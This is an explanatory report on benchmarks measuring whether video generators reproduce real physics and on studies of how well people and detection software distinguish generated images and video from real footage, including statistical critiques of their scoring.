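Physics-IQ does test this. Its makers, mostly at Google DeepMind, filmed 66 small experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. Three fixed cameras recorded each experiment twice, giving 396 videos of eight seconds. A model receives a description and either the first three seconds or only the last frame of those three seconds, and generates the next five seconds. The makers timed the opening to end before the outcome was clear. In the domino scene, it ends when the first domino is tipping but has not touched the second.

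Physics-IQ marks the pixels that change from frame to frame in the real and the generated clip, then calculates their overlap by dividing the area marked in both clips by the area marked in either. If each clip has motion in 1,000 pixels and 500 of these coincide, the overlap is 500/1,500, or 0.33. Physics-IQ calculates the overlap for where things move, where and when they move, and where and how much they move. A fourth measure is the average squared difference between pixel values in the two clips.

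Real events never repeat exactly. The two takes of an experiment overlapped by an average of 0.68 for place and only 0.54 for place and time together. A score of 100 therefore represents the level of agreement between two real takes.

In the first results, from January 2025, Google's VideoPoet scored highest of the eight models, with 29.5, when given three seconds of video. The best result from a single image was 22.8, for Runway Gen 3. OpenAI's Sora came last with 10.0, although its clips were the hardest for an AI judge to pick out when paired with real footage. Sora's score was low partly for a reason unrelated to physics, as it often cut to a new shot despite an instruction to keep the camera still, which reduced the overlap.

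The study's conclusion that physics scores were unrelated to realism rests on only eight models. With so few models, a correlation would need to exceed about 0.7 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the result does not rule out a moderate relationship. Individual clips are better evidence that a video can look realistic and still get the physics wrong. Runway Gen 3 was supposed to show a burning match being lowered into water. In its clip, a candle appeared from nowhere and the match lit it, although every frame looked realistic. In supplementary material for the published paper, Motamed (2026) reports that the rankings broadly agree with human judgements, especially when models differ greatly in quality.

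Single-image scores on the original test have since almost doubled. Sora 2 scored 42.8 in one run in October 2025, and *Cosmos 3* (2026) reports 43.8 for Nvidia's largest Cosmos 3 model. SourcePulse's *physics-IQ-benchmark by google-deepmind*, a third-party summary of the project, lists a top leaderboard score of 62.6.

### How much depends on the test

The audit by Rädsch and colleagues showed how much a score can depend on the wording of the task. Of 198 test clips, 69 had unclear descriptions. One did not give the speed of a ball rolling towards a rubber duck, so a model could reasonably show the ball stopping before it reached the duck. In 59 clips, the real footage contained movement unrelated to the experiment, which the auditors removed from the reference.

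The revised test, Physics-IQ Verified, also scores each clip separately:

$$s = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\frac{r_{\text{MSE}}}{v_{\text{MSE}}} + \sum_{k=1}^{3}\frac{v_k}{r_k}\right)$$

Here $v$ is the generated clip's result on a measure, $r$ is the second real take's result, MSE is the squared pixel difference, and $k$ runs over the three overlap measures. Each fraction is capped at 1. A clip with half the second take's overlap on each of the three overlap measures and four times its squared pixel difference scores (0.25 + 1.5)/4, or 44 out of 100.

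Better prompts alone raised Sora 2's score from 15.7 to 26.5, largely because the camera moved less, but lowered Wan2.2's from 34.8 to 32.2. With the original prompts, Sora 2's score also fell over time, from 40.6 in October 2025 to 16.0 in December and 15.7 the following April, so a score for a closed model is reliable only for the date of the test.

Newer models score somewhat higher. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) lists September 2026 leaderboard scores of 42.7 for Cosmos 3 Super from a single image, 39.8 for MiniMax H3 and 34.8 for xAI's Grok Imagine. The study's modified version of the smaller Cosmos 3 Nano reached 45.8 from an image and 52.1 from video by choosing the most promising of ten attempts. Models trained on the centre camera's footage of the same 66 experiments and tested on the side cameras scored 51.2 and 55.1, partly because they had already seen the scenes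 in training.

Results for the same model vary between teams. *Get the Next Moment Right* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, November 2026) reports scores for MiniMax H3 of 36.4 from an image and 42.9 from video, while *Physical Registry* reports 39.8 and 37.7. Gaps of three to five points between models are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

### Why a blurred or frozen clip can score higher

Li and Wang (2026) found in *What One Sample Cannot See* that CogVideoX can score higher on the original Physics-IQ when its videos are worse. When it removes noise in two steps instead of the usual 50, objects blur and stop moving too soon, but its score rises from 30.1 to 35.6.

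This is because the test compares one generated clip with one recording, although many experiments could end in several ways. Suppose a ball drops onto a peg and falls to the left (position −1) or the right (+1) with equal probability. A model that picks a side at random gives both outcomes the correct probability. It matches the recording half the time and is 2 away the other half, so its average squared error is (0 + 4)/2 = 2. A model that always shows a blurred ball in the middle, at 0, has an error of only 1, although no real ball ends up there.

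The overlap measures have a different loophole. The program counts a frame as a perfect match if neither clip has any motion in it. Suppose a model averages an overlap of 0.3 when it correctly predicts movement. If the probability of movement is $p$, predicting movement scores $0.3p$ on average and predicting stillness scores $1-p$. Predicting stillness therefore scores higher on average unless movement is at least 77% likely.

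Li and Wang's correction uses two generated clips, $x_1$ and $x_2$, for each recording $y$:

$$\text{error} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[d(x_1,y) + d(x_2,y)\right] - \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(x_1,x_2)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two clips. Subtracting half the distance between the model's own clips removes the advantage of always producing the same clip. In the peg example, with plain rather than squared distance, the random model has an average error of 1 − ½ = ½, and the smear has an error of 1.

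A perfect model would get about 1 on a score built from this correction. Two-step generation lowered CogVideoX's score from 0.737 to 0.607 and also lowered the scores of the other four models tested. CogVideoX's overlap with the recording had risen only from 0.17 to 0.20, while the overlap between its own clips had risen from 0.26 to 0.47. Physics-IQ Verified still has the loophole, and two-step generation still raised the scores of CogVideoX and Cosmos on it. A method that gains a few points may therefore have made the clips more alike, or stiller, without improving their physics.

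Even with the correction, the models do not score well. With their normal number of steps, the five scored 0.70 to 0.77. Small patches of motion in random places would earn about 0.70 on the part of the score that measures motion.

### Measuring the laws directly

*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* measures quantities in the generated clip, so it doesn't need a matching recording. For example, a ball thrown at 45 degrees should rise to a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels, whatever its speed, so software can check the ratio in pixels. The benchmark has 40 such tasks, and eight models each made four clips per task from the same starting images.

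For two pendulums with lengths $L_1$ and $L_2$ and swing times $T_1$ and $T_2$, the error and one of the resulting scores are

$$e = \left|\frac{(T_1/T_2)^2}{L_1/L_2} - 1\right|, \qquad s = \frac{1}{1 + e/0.2}$$

A pendulum four times as long should take twice as long to swing. If it takes 1.8 times as long, $e$ is 0.19 and the score is about 0.51. If length has no effect on the swing time, the score is still 0.21, so a low score on such a measure is not evidence of partial understanding.

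The physics score makes up 85% of a clip's total. An AI judge's consistency score makes up the other 15%, and clips that fail the judge's consistency check get no credit for physics. Every free-fall clip passed, but the average total for that task was 26.6. Between 12 and 15 of those points came from consistency, which leaves a physics score of roughly 14 to 17 out of 100. The balls stayed intact and moved continuously, but they did not accelerate correctly.

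| Model | Physics-IQ Verified, from an image | *Last Exam* |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | – | 57.8 |
| MiniMax H3 | 39.8 | 54.9 |
| Cosmos 3 Super | 42.7 | 42.5 |
| Wan2.2 (14B) | 32.2 | 35.7 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 33.4 | 32.0 |

The two tests use different scales, so their rankings can be compared but their scores can't. MiniMax H3 and Cosmos 3 Super rank above Wan2.2 and HunyuanVideo on both tests, but the order within each pair reverses from one test to the other.

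Results also vary widely between tasks. All eight models scored at least 93 on water settling to the same level in connected vessels. Seedance and MiniMax scored above 97 on charged spheres pushing each other apart, but no other model scored above 15. No model earned any physics points for the change in water level when ice containing a stone melts.

The measuring software gave an average physics score of 97.5 to 480 simple animations that obeyed physical laws, so faulty measurement probably does not explain most of the low scores. The check is less reassuring on real model output, where the software ordered pairs of clips the same way as a human rater 51.6% of the time, although two human raters agreed with each other only 56.6% of the time.

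### Can an AI model spot the fake?

A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images and video, can also judge the clips. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) does this with detailed questions about each clip. It found that generators get objects right more often than actions and physics, and that Sora 2 and Veo 3 are well ahead of the open models Wan 2.1 and Cosmos-14B. But Sora 2 scored below several open models on Physics-IQ Verified, perhaps because that test heavily penalizes camera movement. The judges also make mistakes. *Last Exam* cites an accuracy of 88.4% for GPT-5.5 on questions about objects but only 64.6% on questions about physics.

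*VideoASMR-Bench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such models can tell real video from generated video. It uses ASMR videos, which are close-ups of cutting, tapping or brushing with matching sounds that many viewers find relaxing. Small errors in texture, contact or timing should be easy to see in such close-ups. The benchmark has 1,500 real clips, taken from YouTube videos with over 900,000 views, and 2,235 clips from nine generators. The accuracy scores are based on equal numbers of real and generated clips, so guessing would give 50%.

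| Judge | Four generators together | Veo 3.1 Fast only |
|---|---|---|
| People | 87.5% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.8% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 54.6% |

The ten human judges did much better than most of the AI models, though Gemini 3 Pro came close to the judges on Veo clips. The AI models mostly erred by calling generated clips real. On average, they recognized only 12.5% of the clips from the most convincing generator, a version of Veo 3.1, as generated. The models did better with sound, but they relied on watermarks, and their performance fell by about 30 points without them.

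These tests date from late 2025 and do not cover the latest models, but they affect how to interpret the original Physics-IQ study. That study used Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, to measure realism. Gemini picked out Sora's clips only 55.6% of the time, which shows that the clips were hard for Gemini to detect, but not that people would have taken them for real.

### Do video models learn physics?

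One side of the dispute holds that video models imitate appearances. In this view, the models struggle to distinguish causation from correlation because they learn by watching and can't intervene, but their videos can look convincing just by reproducing common patterns from a huge training set. The other side argues that a model can't keep predicting the next moment of a video without learning how objects move and fall, so larger models and better training should reduce the failures.

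The free-fall result favours the first view. The models produce the look of a falling ball, which is common in training videos, but not the acceleration that defines free fall. Their successes also partly fit this view. A single picture can show level water or separated spheres, so a model could get these right by reproducing a familiar final image.

Other results are hard to explain by imitation of appearances alone. In 32 scenes, Li and Wang gave Cosmos 3 Nano the second of real video that came before the starting frame. Its corrected score rose by 0.097, whereas repeating the starting frame instead made no detectable difference. When they shuffled the past frames in 15 of the scenes, the score was 0.067 lower than with the correct order. The shuffled frames contain the same objects and colours, so the model must have been using some information about motion.

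The scores also give limited support to the claim that failures shrink with scale. Given a single image, the three Cosmos 3 models score 32.7, 37.3 and 42.7 on Physics-IQ Verified, from smallest to largest. The step from Nano, with 16 billion parameters, to Super, with 64 billion, adds 5.4 points. When the models are given three seconds of video instead, the same step adds only 1.6 points, from 46.4 to 48.0. Extra size seems to help less when the input already shows how things are moving.

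Better training can raise scores as much as a fourfold increase in model size. *Physical Registry* added tokens to Nano that start from another network's forecast of the coming frames, and trained them to match what actually happened. With 0.45% more parameters, Nano's image-to-video score rose from 37.3 to 43.6, slightly above Super's. Extra training videos alone don't seem to explain such gains, since ordinary training on the same collection left a small Wan model's score almost unchanged. Some of the improvement could still come from the loophole that Li and Wang found, because the test compares single clips with single recordings.

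The evidence therefore suggests that models trained only on video can learn some dynamics, but that realism arrives well before correct physics. The Rubik's Cube experiment supports the same conclusion.

Liu and colleagues compared 100 clips each from Wan2.2-VACE and MiniMax H3 with the real recordings to see what goes wrong. Most failures were missing or wrong events, such as a ball that should have rolled down a glass panel but returned to the table. The researchers then had GPT-6 Astra plan the next event, guided the video model towards it for a short stretch, checked the result and repeated the process. MiniMax H3's score rose from 36.4 to 38.4 when it started from an image and from 42.9 to 47.4 when it started from video. The video models thus fail partly because they don't correctly predict what should happen next, but even with a strong language model planning the events, H3 scored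 less than half of what a second take of the real experiment would get.

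## Can people tell generated images from photographs?

The most direct test of photorealism is to show people a mix of photographs and generated images and ask which are which. US adults correctly identified about 71% of images from early versions of Midjourney, a commercial image generator, as generated, but only 54% of those from models released since 2025, according to Das's *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, a December 2026 analysis from the research group Epoch AI.

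To get a sense of how large this change is, suppose that viewers recognize some generated images with certainty and guess at random on the rest. To identify 71%, they would have to recognize 42% and guess correctly on half of the other 58%. To identify 54%, they would have to recognize only 8%.

### The real-or-generated task

In the usual experiment, a viewer sees one picture at a time and labels it real or generated. The share of correct labels can mislead because it depends on the mix of pictures and on the viewer's tendency to favor one answer. A viewer who always answers "generated" scores 50% if half the pictures are generated and 67% if two thirds are. The 200 participants in *Human vs. AI* (2024) each saw 20 photographs and 40 generated pictures, so two thirds were generated.

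Researchers therefore need to measure accuracy on both generated pictures and photographs. In a small test by the survey company Conjointly, 301 US adults judged six photographs and six pictures of similar subjects from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model (Lee, 2025, *Can consumers distinguish between real and AI images in 2025?*). The generated picture of Varenna, a lakeside town in Italy, was recognized by 74% of viewers, and the generated iguana by only 43%. But 67% also called the real photograph of Varenna generated, compared with 31% for the real iguana. Many viewers apparently distrust any picture of a pretty lakeside town, so the 74% alone doesn't show that the generator made a less convincing picture of Varenna than of the iguana.

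A measure called d-prime separates the ability to see a difference from the habit of giving one answer:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is the share of generated pictures that viewers call generated, and $F$ is the share of photographs they call generated. The function $z$ converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. In this model, every picture gives the viewer some impression of artificiality, and the viewer answers "generated" when that impression passes a personal threshold. Lowering the threshold raises $z(H)$ and $z(F)$ equally, so only a real difference between the two kinds of picture can make $z(H)$ larger than $z(F)$.

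For Varenna, $d'$ is 0.64 − 0.44 = 0.20. For the iguana, it is −0.18 + 0.50 = 0.32. The difference between these values could be due to chance, but there is no sign that viewers were better at telling apart the images of the town than those of the iguana. Both values are low, as a $d'$ of 0 means that viewers see no difference. For someone who makes both kinds of mistake equally often, a $d'$ of 1 gives 69% accuracy and a $d'$ of 3 gives 93%.

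Viewers in the Epoch AI figures identified 54% of generated images, which is close to chance only if they also mistook about half of photographs for generated images. If they mistook only 20%, $d'$ would be 0.94, much better than guessing. Other recent tests suggest that the share of photographs mistaken is nearer to half.

### Results since 2023

*We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reports one such test, a web experiment in which 165 participants completed 233 sessions of 20 pictures each, drawn from a set of 120. The photographs came from a large web collection and showed men or women who were not obvious celebrities. Pavão used their captions as prompts for Midjourney v7, ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results. Participants took an average of 7.3 seconds per picture. They were right about 55.8% of the photographs and 51.8% of the generated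 pictures, so $H$ is 0.518, $F$ is 0.442 and $d'$ is only 0.19. The participants came mainly through personal and professional networks and were probably more familiar with AI than most people, which should have helped them.

Conjointly's viewers did no better, correctly identifying about 49% of the photographs and 52% of the generated pictures, although 42% felt confident they could tell the difference. Only 9% labelled at least nine of the twelve pictures correctly, compared with the roughly 7% expected from guessing. Neither age nor experience with AI tools made a statistically significant difference.

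Microsoft tested this with an online quiz. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, by Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, reports that 62% of about 287,000 answers from over 12,500 players were right. According to PC Gamer, each player saw about 22 pictures from a bank of 350 photographs and 700 pictures made with models such as DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6 and Stable Diffusion 3. Some of the 700 were "inpaintings", in which a model fills in part of an existing picture and can leave most of the original intact. If the quiz drew evenly from the bank, a player who always answered "generated" would have scored 67%, so the 62% alone is weak evidence of how well players could see a difference.

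Viewers did considerably better in a much larger experiment. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, collected 749,828 answers from 50,444 visitors to a public website during 2024. The main phase used 149 photographs of people and 450 generated pictures of similar scenes from Midjourney, Adobe's Firefly and Stable Diffusion. Visitors correctly identified 74% of the photographs and 76% of the generated pictures.

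The table also includes Conjointly's two earlier surveys and *Seeing is not always believing* (2023), an experiment with images from the web. The last column is calculated from the two percentages beside it. It describes the viewers as a group, and individuals may differ.

| Test | Right on generated | Right on photographs | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Seeing is not always believing*, 2023 | 56% | 67% | 0.58 |
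| Conjointly, June 2023 | 56% | 57% | 0.33 |
| Kamali and colleagues, 2024 | 76% | 74% | 1.35 |
| Conjointly, October 2024 | 48% | 51% | −0.03 |
| Conjointly, September 2025 | 52% | 49% | 0.03 |
| Pavão, 2025 | 52% | 56% | 0.19 |

Differences between the tests are more likely than changes in the generators to explain why detection rates in the table rise sharply in early 2024 and then fall sharply. The website told visitors the right answer after every picture, so they could learn as they went. It also left out visitors who failed to recognize one obviously fake image. The researchers chose realistic pictures, but they also wanted examples of many different faults. A comparison like Das's, which tested older and newer models with viewers from one population, is therefore a better guide to progress than results from separate studies.

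### How the choice of pictures changes the result

The researchers chose the 450 generated pictures in the 2024 experiment from more than 3,000 that they had made. To measure the effect of this choice, Kamali and colleagues took 39 of the chosen pictures, ranging from easy to hard to detect, and ran each prompt again at least 11 times, which gave 482 new, unselected pictures. The chosen picture was harder to detect than 84% of the new ones from its prompt. For one Stable Diffusion prompt, viewers detected the chosen picture 37% of the time, while detection rates for the 12 new pictures ranged from 42% to 83%, with a median of 59%.

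Viewers detected unselected pictures more often than hand-picked ones, by an average of about 8 percentage points for Midjourney, 17 for Stable Diffusion and 19 for Firefly. The difference was largest for the most deceptive hand-picked pictures. It averaged 31 points where viewers had detected the hand-picked picture 30 to 50% of the time, and 4 points where they had detected it more than 80% of the time. This contrast partly reflects the grouping, since the first group consists of the pictures that happened to turn out best. The averages for each generator are therefore a fairer measure of the effect of choosing by hand.

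Even a mediocre generator can do well if someone picks its best output. If one picture in ten is convincing, a batch of twelve has a 72% chance of containing at least one that is. Pavão argues that hand-picking is realistic because people who share generated pictures usually choose the best of several attempts. That argument is reasonable for a person trying to make one convincing fake, but a program that posted thousands of unchecked pictures would be easier to catch, at least with 2024 models.

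The choice of photographs matters just as much. In the 2024 experiment, the share of viewers who correctly called a photograph real ranged from 28% for the hardest to 92% for the easiest. Viewers will score worse on polished travel pictures than on cluttered snapshots, even if the generated pictures stay the same. Famous photographs raise scores because viewers may remember them. The photograph that viewers most often reported having seen before was a portrait of Martin Luther King Jr. Kamali and colleagues discarded answers about images that viewers reported having seen before, about 2% of the total.

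To study the ambiguous cases, the researchers also removed 68 generated pictures and 4 photographs that more than 90% of viewers had labelled correctly. With the 68 included, average accuracy on generated pictures would have been at least 78%.

A survey's average accuracy can be unreliable if it uses few pictures, even with many viewers. Conjointly's September 2025 survey had only six generated pictures. Excluding the Varenna picture lowers accuracy on them from 52% to 48%. Both figures are near chance, but removing that one picture changes the average as much as it changed between the 2024 and 2025 surveys.

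*Human vs. AI* also provides only limited evidence about images of 1024 by 1024 pixels, because it shrank its Stable Diffusion XL pictures to 640 by 480 to match the photographs. The smaller size has less than a third as many pixels. Shrinking can hide garbled lettering, smeared jewellery and odd skin texture, so people who mistake a shrunken picture for a photograph might recognise it as generated at full size.

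### What gives a picture away

Time helps viewers find such details. After a visitor's first five pictures, the 2024 experiment showed each picture for a random length of time. Accuracy on generated pictures was 72% after one second, 77% after five, 80% after ten and 82% after twenty. Accuracy on photographs rose from 72% at one second to 77% at five, then levelled off. $d'$ therefore rose from about 1.2 at one second to 1.65 at twenty. Longer viewing probably helps less with photographs because viewers can find a definite fault in a fake, but rarely definite proof that a picture is real.

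Some generated pictures were much easier to detect with more viewing time. The share of viewers who detected one Stable Diffusion group picture rose from 27% after one second to 70% after twenty. Viewers did worse than chance on 43% of the generated pictures when they had one second, and on 17% when they had twenty seconds or unlimited time.

Pavão found the same tendency a year later. Accuracy was close to chance for quick answers and rose with viewing time. However, those participants chose how long to look, so some may have looked longer because they had already noticed something suspicious. The random display times in the 2024 experiment rule out this explanation.

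Kamali and colleagues also checked which faults the pictures contained. They examined 218 generated pictures that fewer than 80% of viewers had detected, and sorted the faults into five types:

- Anatomical faults, such as extra fingers or an overlong neck.
- Stylistic faults, such as waxy skin or the lighting of a film poster.
- Functional faults, such as slack guitar strings or a backpack strap that merges into a jacket.
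- Violations of physics, such as shadows that point in different directions.
- Sociocultural faults, such as soldiers in uniforms that their army does not use.

Viewers tended to overlook functional faults, which were the most common kind. These faults appeared in 59% of these pictures, but viewers mentioned them in only 21% of their comments. They mentioned anatomy in 61% of comments, though anatomical faults appeared in 51% of the pictures. Functional faults also took longer to notice. With one second to look, viewers detected 55% of the pictures that had them, compared with 59% for anatomical faults and 60% for stylistic ones. Extra time helped most with functional faults, which are often away from the main subject.

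Accuracy also depends on the subject of the picture. Microsoft's players did best on portraits and worst on natural and urban landscapes. In the 2024 experiment, portraits were the hardest kind, and 72.7% of answers about generated portraits were right, compared with 77.2% for full-length pictures of one person. The results are compatible because every scene in the 2024 experiment was meant to show people. A landscape has no face or hands to inspect, a portrait has a face, and a full-length picture also has hands, clothes and a setting.

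However, accuracy did not always rise with the complexity of the scene. It was 76.2% for posed groups but 73.4% for candid groups, which the researchers ranked as the most complex. Removing the most obvious fakes probably narrowed the differences between scene types, since pictures other than portraits were harder to generate without visible faults.

### Can viewers learn to do better?

There is only modest evidence that average results close to 50% hide a minority who are much better at this task. In the 2024 experiment, 34% of visitors who judged at least ten pictures got nine or ten of the first ten right. About 1% would do so by guessing, but 24% would if every visitor had the same 75% chance on each picture. In Pavão's experiment, the standard deviation of session scores was 14 percentage points, compared with about 11 for pure guessing on 20 pictures.

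Training might help people recognize generated faces, a skill few have to begin with. In a study published in June 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, researchers at the Australian National University trained 45 people to do this. *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery* (Yildirim, 2026) describes the method. Participants first labelled a series of faces as real or generated, then completed six blocks of 96 trials. In each trial, they learned whether the faces were real and rated them on qualities such as symmetry and expressiveness. On average, they rated generated faces as more symmetrical, proportionate and attractive, and real faces as more expressive, distinctive and memorable.

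When the participants returned to the original task, their average accuracy had "nearly doubled", and the best of them were almost perfect. Since only the best came close to 100%, the group's average probably started below 50%, which is worse than guessing. A rise from 40% to 75%, for example, would fit. Kamali and colleagues cite earlier research with a similar result, in which viewers judged generated white faces to be human more often than real ones.

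A score below chance suggests that viewers can see some difference between generated faces and photographs, since someone who labels 40% of faces correctly could score 60% by reversing every answer. The untrained participants may have noticed that the generated faces were more regular and attractive, and taken this as a sign that they were real. On this reading, the images still had a flaw, but most viewers didn't know how to interpret it. By the strict definition of photorealism, the same faces would count as photorealistic for untrained viewers but not for trained ones.

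The researchers attribute the flaw to the way generators learn, which they say relies on a mathematical average of the training faces. That is too simple for a diffusion model, whose small steps avoid such an average, though guidance could still pull faces towards the typical. Users can counteract this, as the researchers did in the 2024 experiment when they adjusted Stable Diffusion to add wrinkles and other imperfections.

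It is also unclear what the participants learned. The researchers only speculate that attention to overall impressions caused the improvement. Seeing the correct answers in 576 trials could have helped participants regardless of what they rated, and they may have learned the peculiarities of one set of faces. *Is it AI?*, a student thesis by Ederer, randomly assigned 192 people to receive training or none before they judged photorealistic images. The training had virtually no effect on overall accuracy, though it raised accuracy in some categories of image and lowered it in others. Training may work better for faces because they all share one layout, so a viewer can learn what a typical one looks like.

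### Professionals and commercial photographs

Everypixel's small comparison of commercial scenes also included real photographs. Thirteen production professionals judged pairs of pictures without knowing where they came from. Rebules reports that when a photograph was paired with an image from GPT Image 2, they preferred the photograph for photographic plausibility 51.7% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant. Still, GPT Image 2 ranked above photography in the overall comparison, which combined results from all the pairings.

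A result this close to 50% does not rule out a moderate preference. The test had four contestants, so there were six possible pairings. If the 863 judgements were spread evenly, each pairing had about 144, which gives a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points. The 51.7% is also not comparable with the accuracy scores in other studies, because the professionals chose the more plausible of two pictures and did not have to say whether either was real.

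Generated images may also be especially hard to tell from commercial photographs, because photographers often retouch commercial work, removing the blemishes and clutter that would help to identify it as real. Kamali and colleagues suggest that retouching is one reason portraits are hard to judge. GPT Image 2 might therefore do less well against ordinary phone pictures of the same scenes.

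## Can people tell generated video from real footage?

In DF26, the September 2026 collection of five-second clips of public speakers, viewers recognized 52.6% of the fully synthetic clips as fake. The same viewers recognized 74.5% of the fakes in CelebDF++ and 69.8% of those in DeepSpeak v2, two collections whose fakes alter or animate a real person's face. This is the most direct comparison so far between fully synthetic video and older kinds of deepfake.

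### Whole scenes and altered faces

To build CelebDF++, Li, Zhu and colleagues (*Celeb-DF++*, 2025) used 22 methods to make fakes from 590 YouTube interviews with 59 celebrities. Eight methods swap faces, seven make a celebrity copy another person's movements, and seven animate a celebrity's face to match a sound recording. DeepSpeak shows people talking and gesturing in front of webcams. According to *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (2025), its fakes are face swaps, lip-syncs that change only the mouth, and avatars that a model animates from a single still image.

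The fake clips in DF26 are all generated video rather than altered footage. Four commercial generators (Kling 3.0, Veo 3.1, Wan 2.6 and Grok Imagine 1.0) made clips only from text. Three open models (Wan 2.2, HunyuanVideo 1.5 and LTX 2.3) made some clips from text and others from the first frame of a real clip. An AI model wrote the text prompts by describing frames of the real clips, so the real and generated speakers look alike and sit in similar rooms.

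Shykula and colleagues collected 232 sessions from an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. In each session, a volunteer judged 30 muted five-second clips, five real and five fake from each of three collections, and could replay each clip up to ten times. Accuracy on real clips was similar for all three, at 76.0% for DF26, 75.5% for CelebDF++ and 72.8% for DeepSpeak, so the differences between collections come from the fake clips. Viewers' $d'$, which measures how well they separate real from fake regardless of any tendency to favor one answer, was 0.77 for DF26, 1.35 for CelebDF++ and 1.13 for DeepSpeak.

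Viewers in Shykula and colleagues' study did clearly better than guessing, calling 52.6% of the generated clips fake but only 24% of the real ones. The paper describes 52.6% as near chance, but if the generated clips had looked exactly like real ones, viewers would have called 24% of them fake, not 50%. The $d'$ of 0.77 corresponds to about 65% accuracy for someone who mislabels real and generated clips equally often.

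The averages also combine methods of very different quality. This table groups the answers by method.

| Clips | Answers | Called fake |
|---|---|---|
| CelebDF++, face swaps | 394 | 59% |
| CelebDF++, animated faces | 758 | 83% |
| DF26, commercial models, from text | 493 | 65% |
| DF26, open models, from text | 310 | 47% |
| DF26, open models, from a real first frame | 348 | 35% |
| DF26, real clips | 1,150 | 24% |

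The counts for DF26's fakes average 51.1%, slightly below the published 52.6%, but the pattern is clear. CelebDF++'s high score comes mainly from its animated faces. Viewers recognized 59% of its face swaps and 58% of DF26's text-generated clips as fake. A whole scene generated from text was therefore about as hard to recognize as a face swap, and a scene that started from a real frame was considerably harder.

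Some old face swaps still fooled viewers more often than most of the new generators did. Viewers knew that a swap was fake only 48% of the time when it was made with the original 2020 Celeb-DF method, and 42% of the time when it was made with HifiFace, a 2021 method, though the HifiFace figure is based on 48 answers. The swaps were also at a disadvantage, because Li, Zhu and colleagues chose celebrities partly so that viewers would notice faults in familiar faces.

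The most convincing clips came from LTX 2.3 when it started from a real frame. Viewers called 25.2% of them fake, close to the 24.0% for real clips. These clips met the strict definition of photorealistic for these viewers at this length, although with 107 answers the true share called fake could be several points higher.

### How detection software did

Shykula and colleagues also tested nine detection programs on CelebDF++ and DF26. All nine had been trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of altered faces. Each program's score is the probability that it rates a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random real clip, so guessing gives 50%. The programs scored 76% to 94% on CelebDF++ but 44% to 70% on DF26, and the one that did best on CelebDF++ fell to 49.8%. The students' $d'$ of 0.77 corresponds to about 71% on this scale, close to the best program's score on DF26.

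Outdated training explains much of the failure. The researchers retrained the best program, GenD-PE, on official speeches from one generator, HunyuanVideo, and tested it on the other two kinds of scene. Its average rose from 76.0% to 82.3%, and it scored at least 93% on clips from Grok Imagine, Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6, none of which it had trained on. However, training it on LTX clips instead lowered the average to 72.3%.

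Software can also pick up traces that people miss. Three of the original nine programs scored about 80% to 84% on the LTX clips that viewers could hardly tell from real ones.

### Runway's test and its 20 clips

In January 2026, the company Runway published *The Turing Reel*, a test of its own model, Gen-4.5. 1,043 people each judged 20 five-second clips, ten real and ten generated. The real clips were stock footage of faces, people in motion, animals, nature and cities. Gen-4.5 received the first frame of each real clip and generated a continuation. Runway stood to benefit if viewers could not spot the generated clips, but it generated each clip only once rather than picking the best of several attempts.

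Participants classified 57.1% of clips correctly (58.0% of real clips and 56.1% of generated ones), which gives a $d'$ of about 0.36. Only 99 participants (9.5%) classified at least 15 of the 20 clips correctly. Runway concluded from this that over 90% of participants "could not reliably distinguish" its clips from real video.

That conclusion partly reflects how short the test was. If a viewer has probability $p$ of judging each clip correctly, the probability of reaching 15 is

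$$P(X \ge 15) = \sum_{k=15}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{20-k}$$

If everyone were purely guessing ($p = 0.5$), about 2% would pass, or 22 people out of 1,043. If everyone's true accuracy were 57.1%, about 8% would pass, or 83 people. The actual number was 99, only slightly more than 83, so the result is roughly consistent with every participant having the same slight ability and luck deciding who passed.

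Runway chose 15 because it is the lowest score that someone guessing would reach less than 5% of the time. In a test of 200 clips, the same rule would give a threshold of 113.

| True accuracy | Reach 15 of 20 | Reach 113 of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 4% |
| 57.1% | 8% | 60% |
| 65% | 25% | over 99% |
| 75% | 62% | over 99% |

A longer test could have led to the headline that most people can tell the difference, even with the same videos and viewers. A viewer who judges 65% of clips correctly would still fail Runway's test three times out of four. The average accuracy of 57.1% is more useful because it does not depend on a pass mark. It shows that viewers could see a small difference but still misjudged more than four clips in ten.

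Results also varied by subject. Viewers got 58% to 65% right on clips of people, but only 45% to 47% on animals and architecture. Each category had thousands of answers, so the scores below 50% are unlikely to be due to chance. Viewers may have noticed a difference and misread it, as untrained viewers seem to do with generated faces, or a few unusual clips may have misled many people.

### The effect of a real first frame

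A smaller experiment seems to contradict Runway's. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 18 real and 18 generated clips. The silent clips lasted 8 to 12 seconds and showed film scenes, historical footage or natural environments. Viewers were right 60% of the time. They recognized 79% of the clips generated from a starting image, 43% of those generated from text, and 49% of the "outpainted" clips, in which a model had extended real footage beyond its original borders.

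Runway's clips also started from an image, yet viewers recognized only 56.1% of them. The main reason for the difference is probably the model. Sarfraz and colleagues used a different model for each technique. Their text-based clips came from Google's Veo 3, one of the strongest models of 2025, while their image-based clips came from LTX Video, an open model from 2024 designed for speed. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of a starting image from the effect of a weaker model. It also had only six clips per technique.

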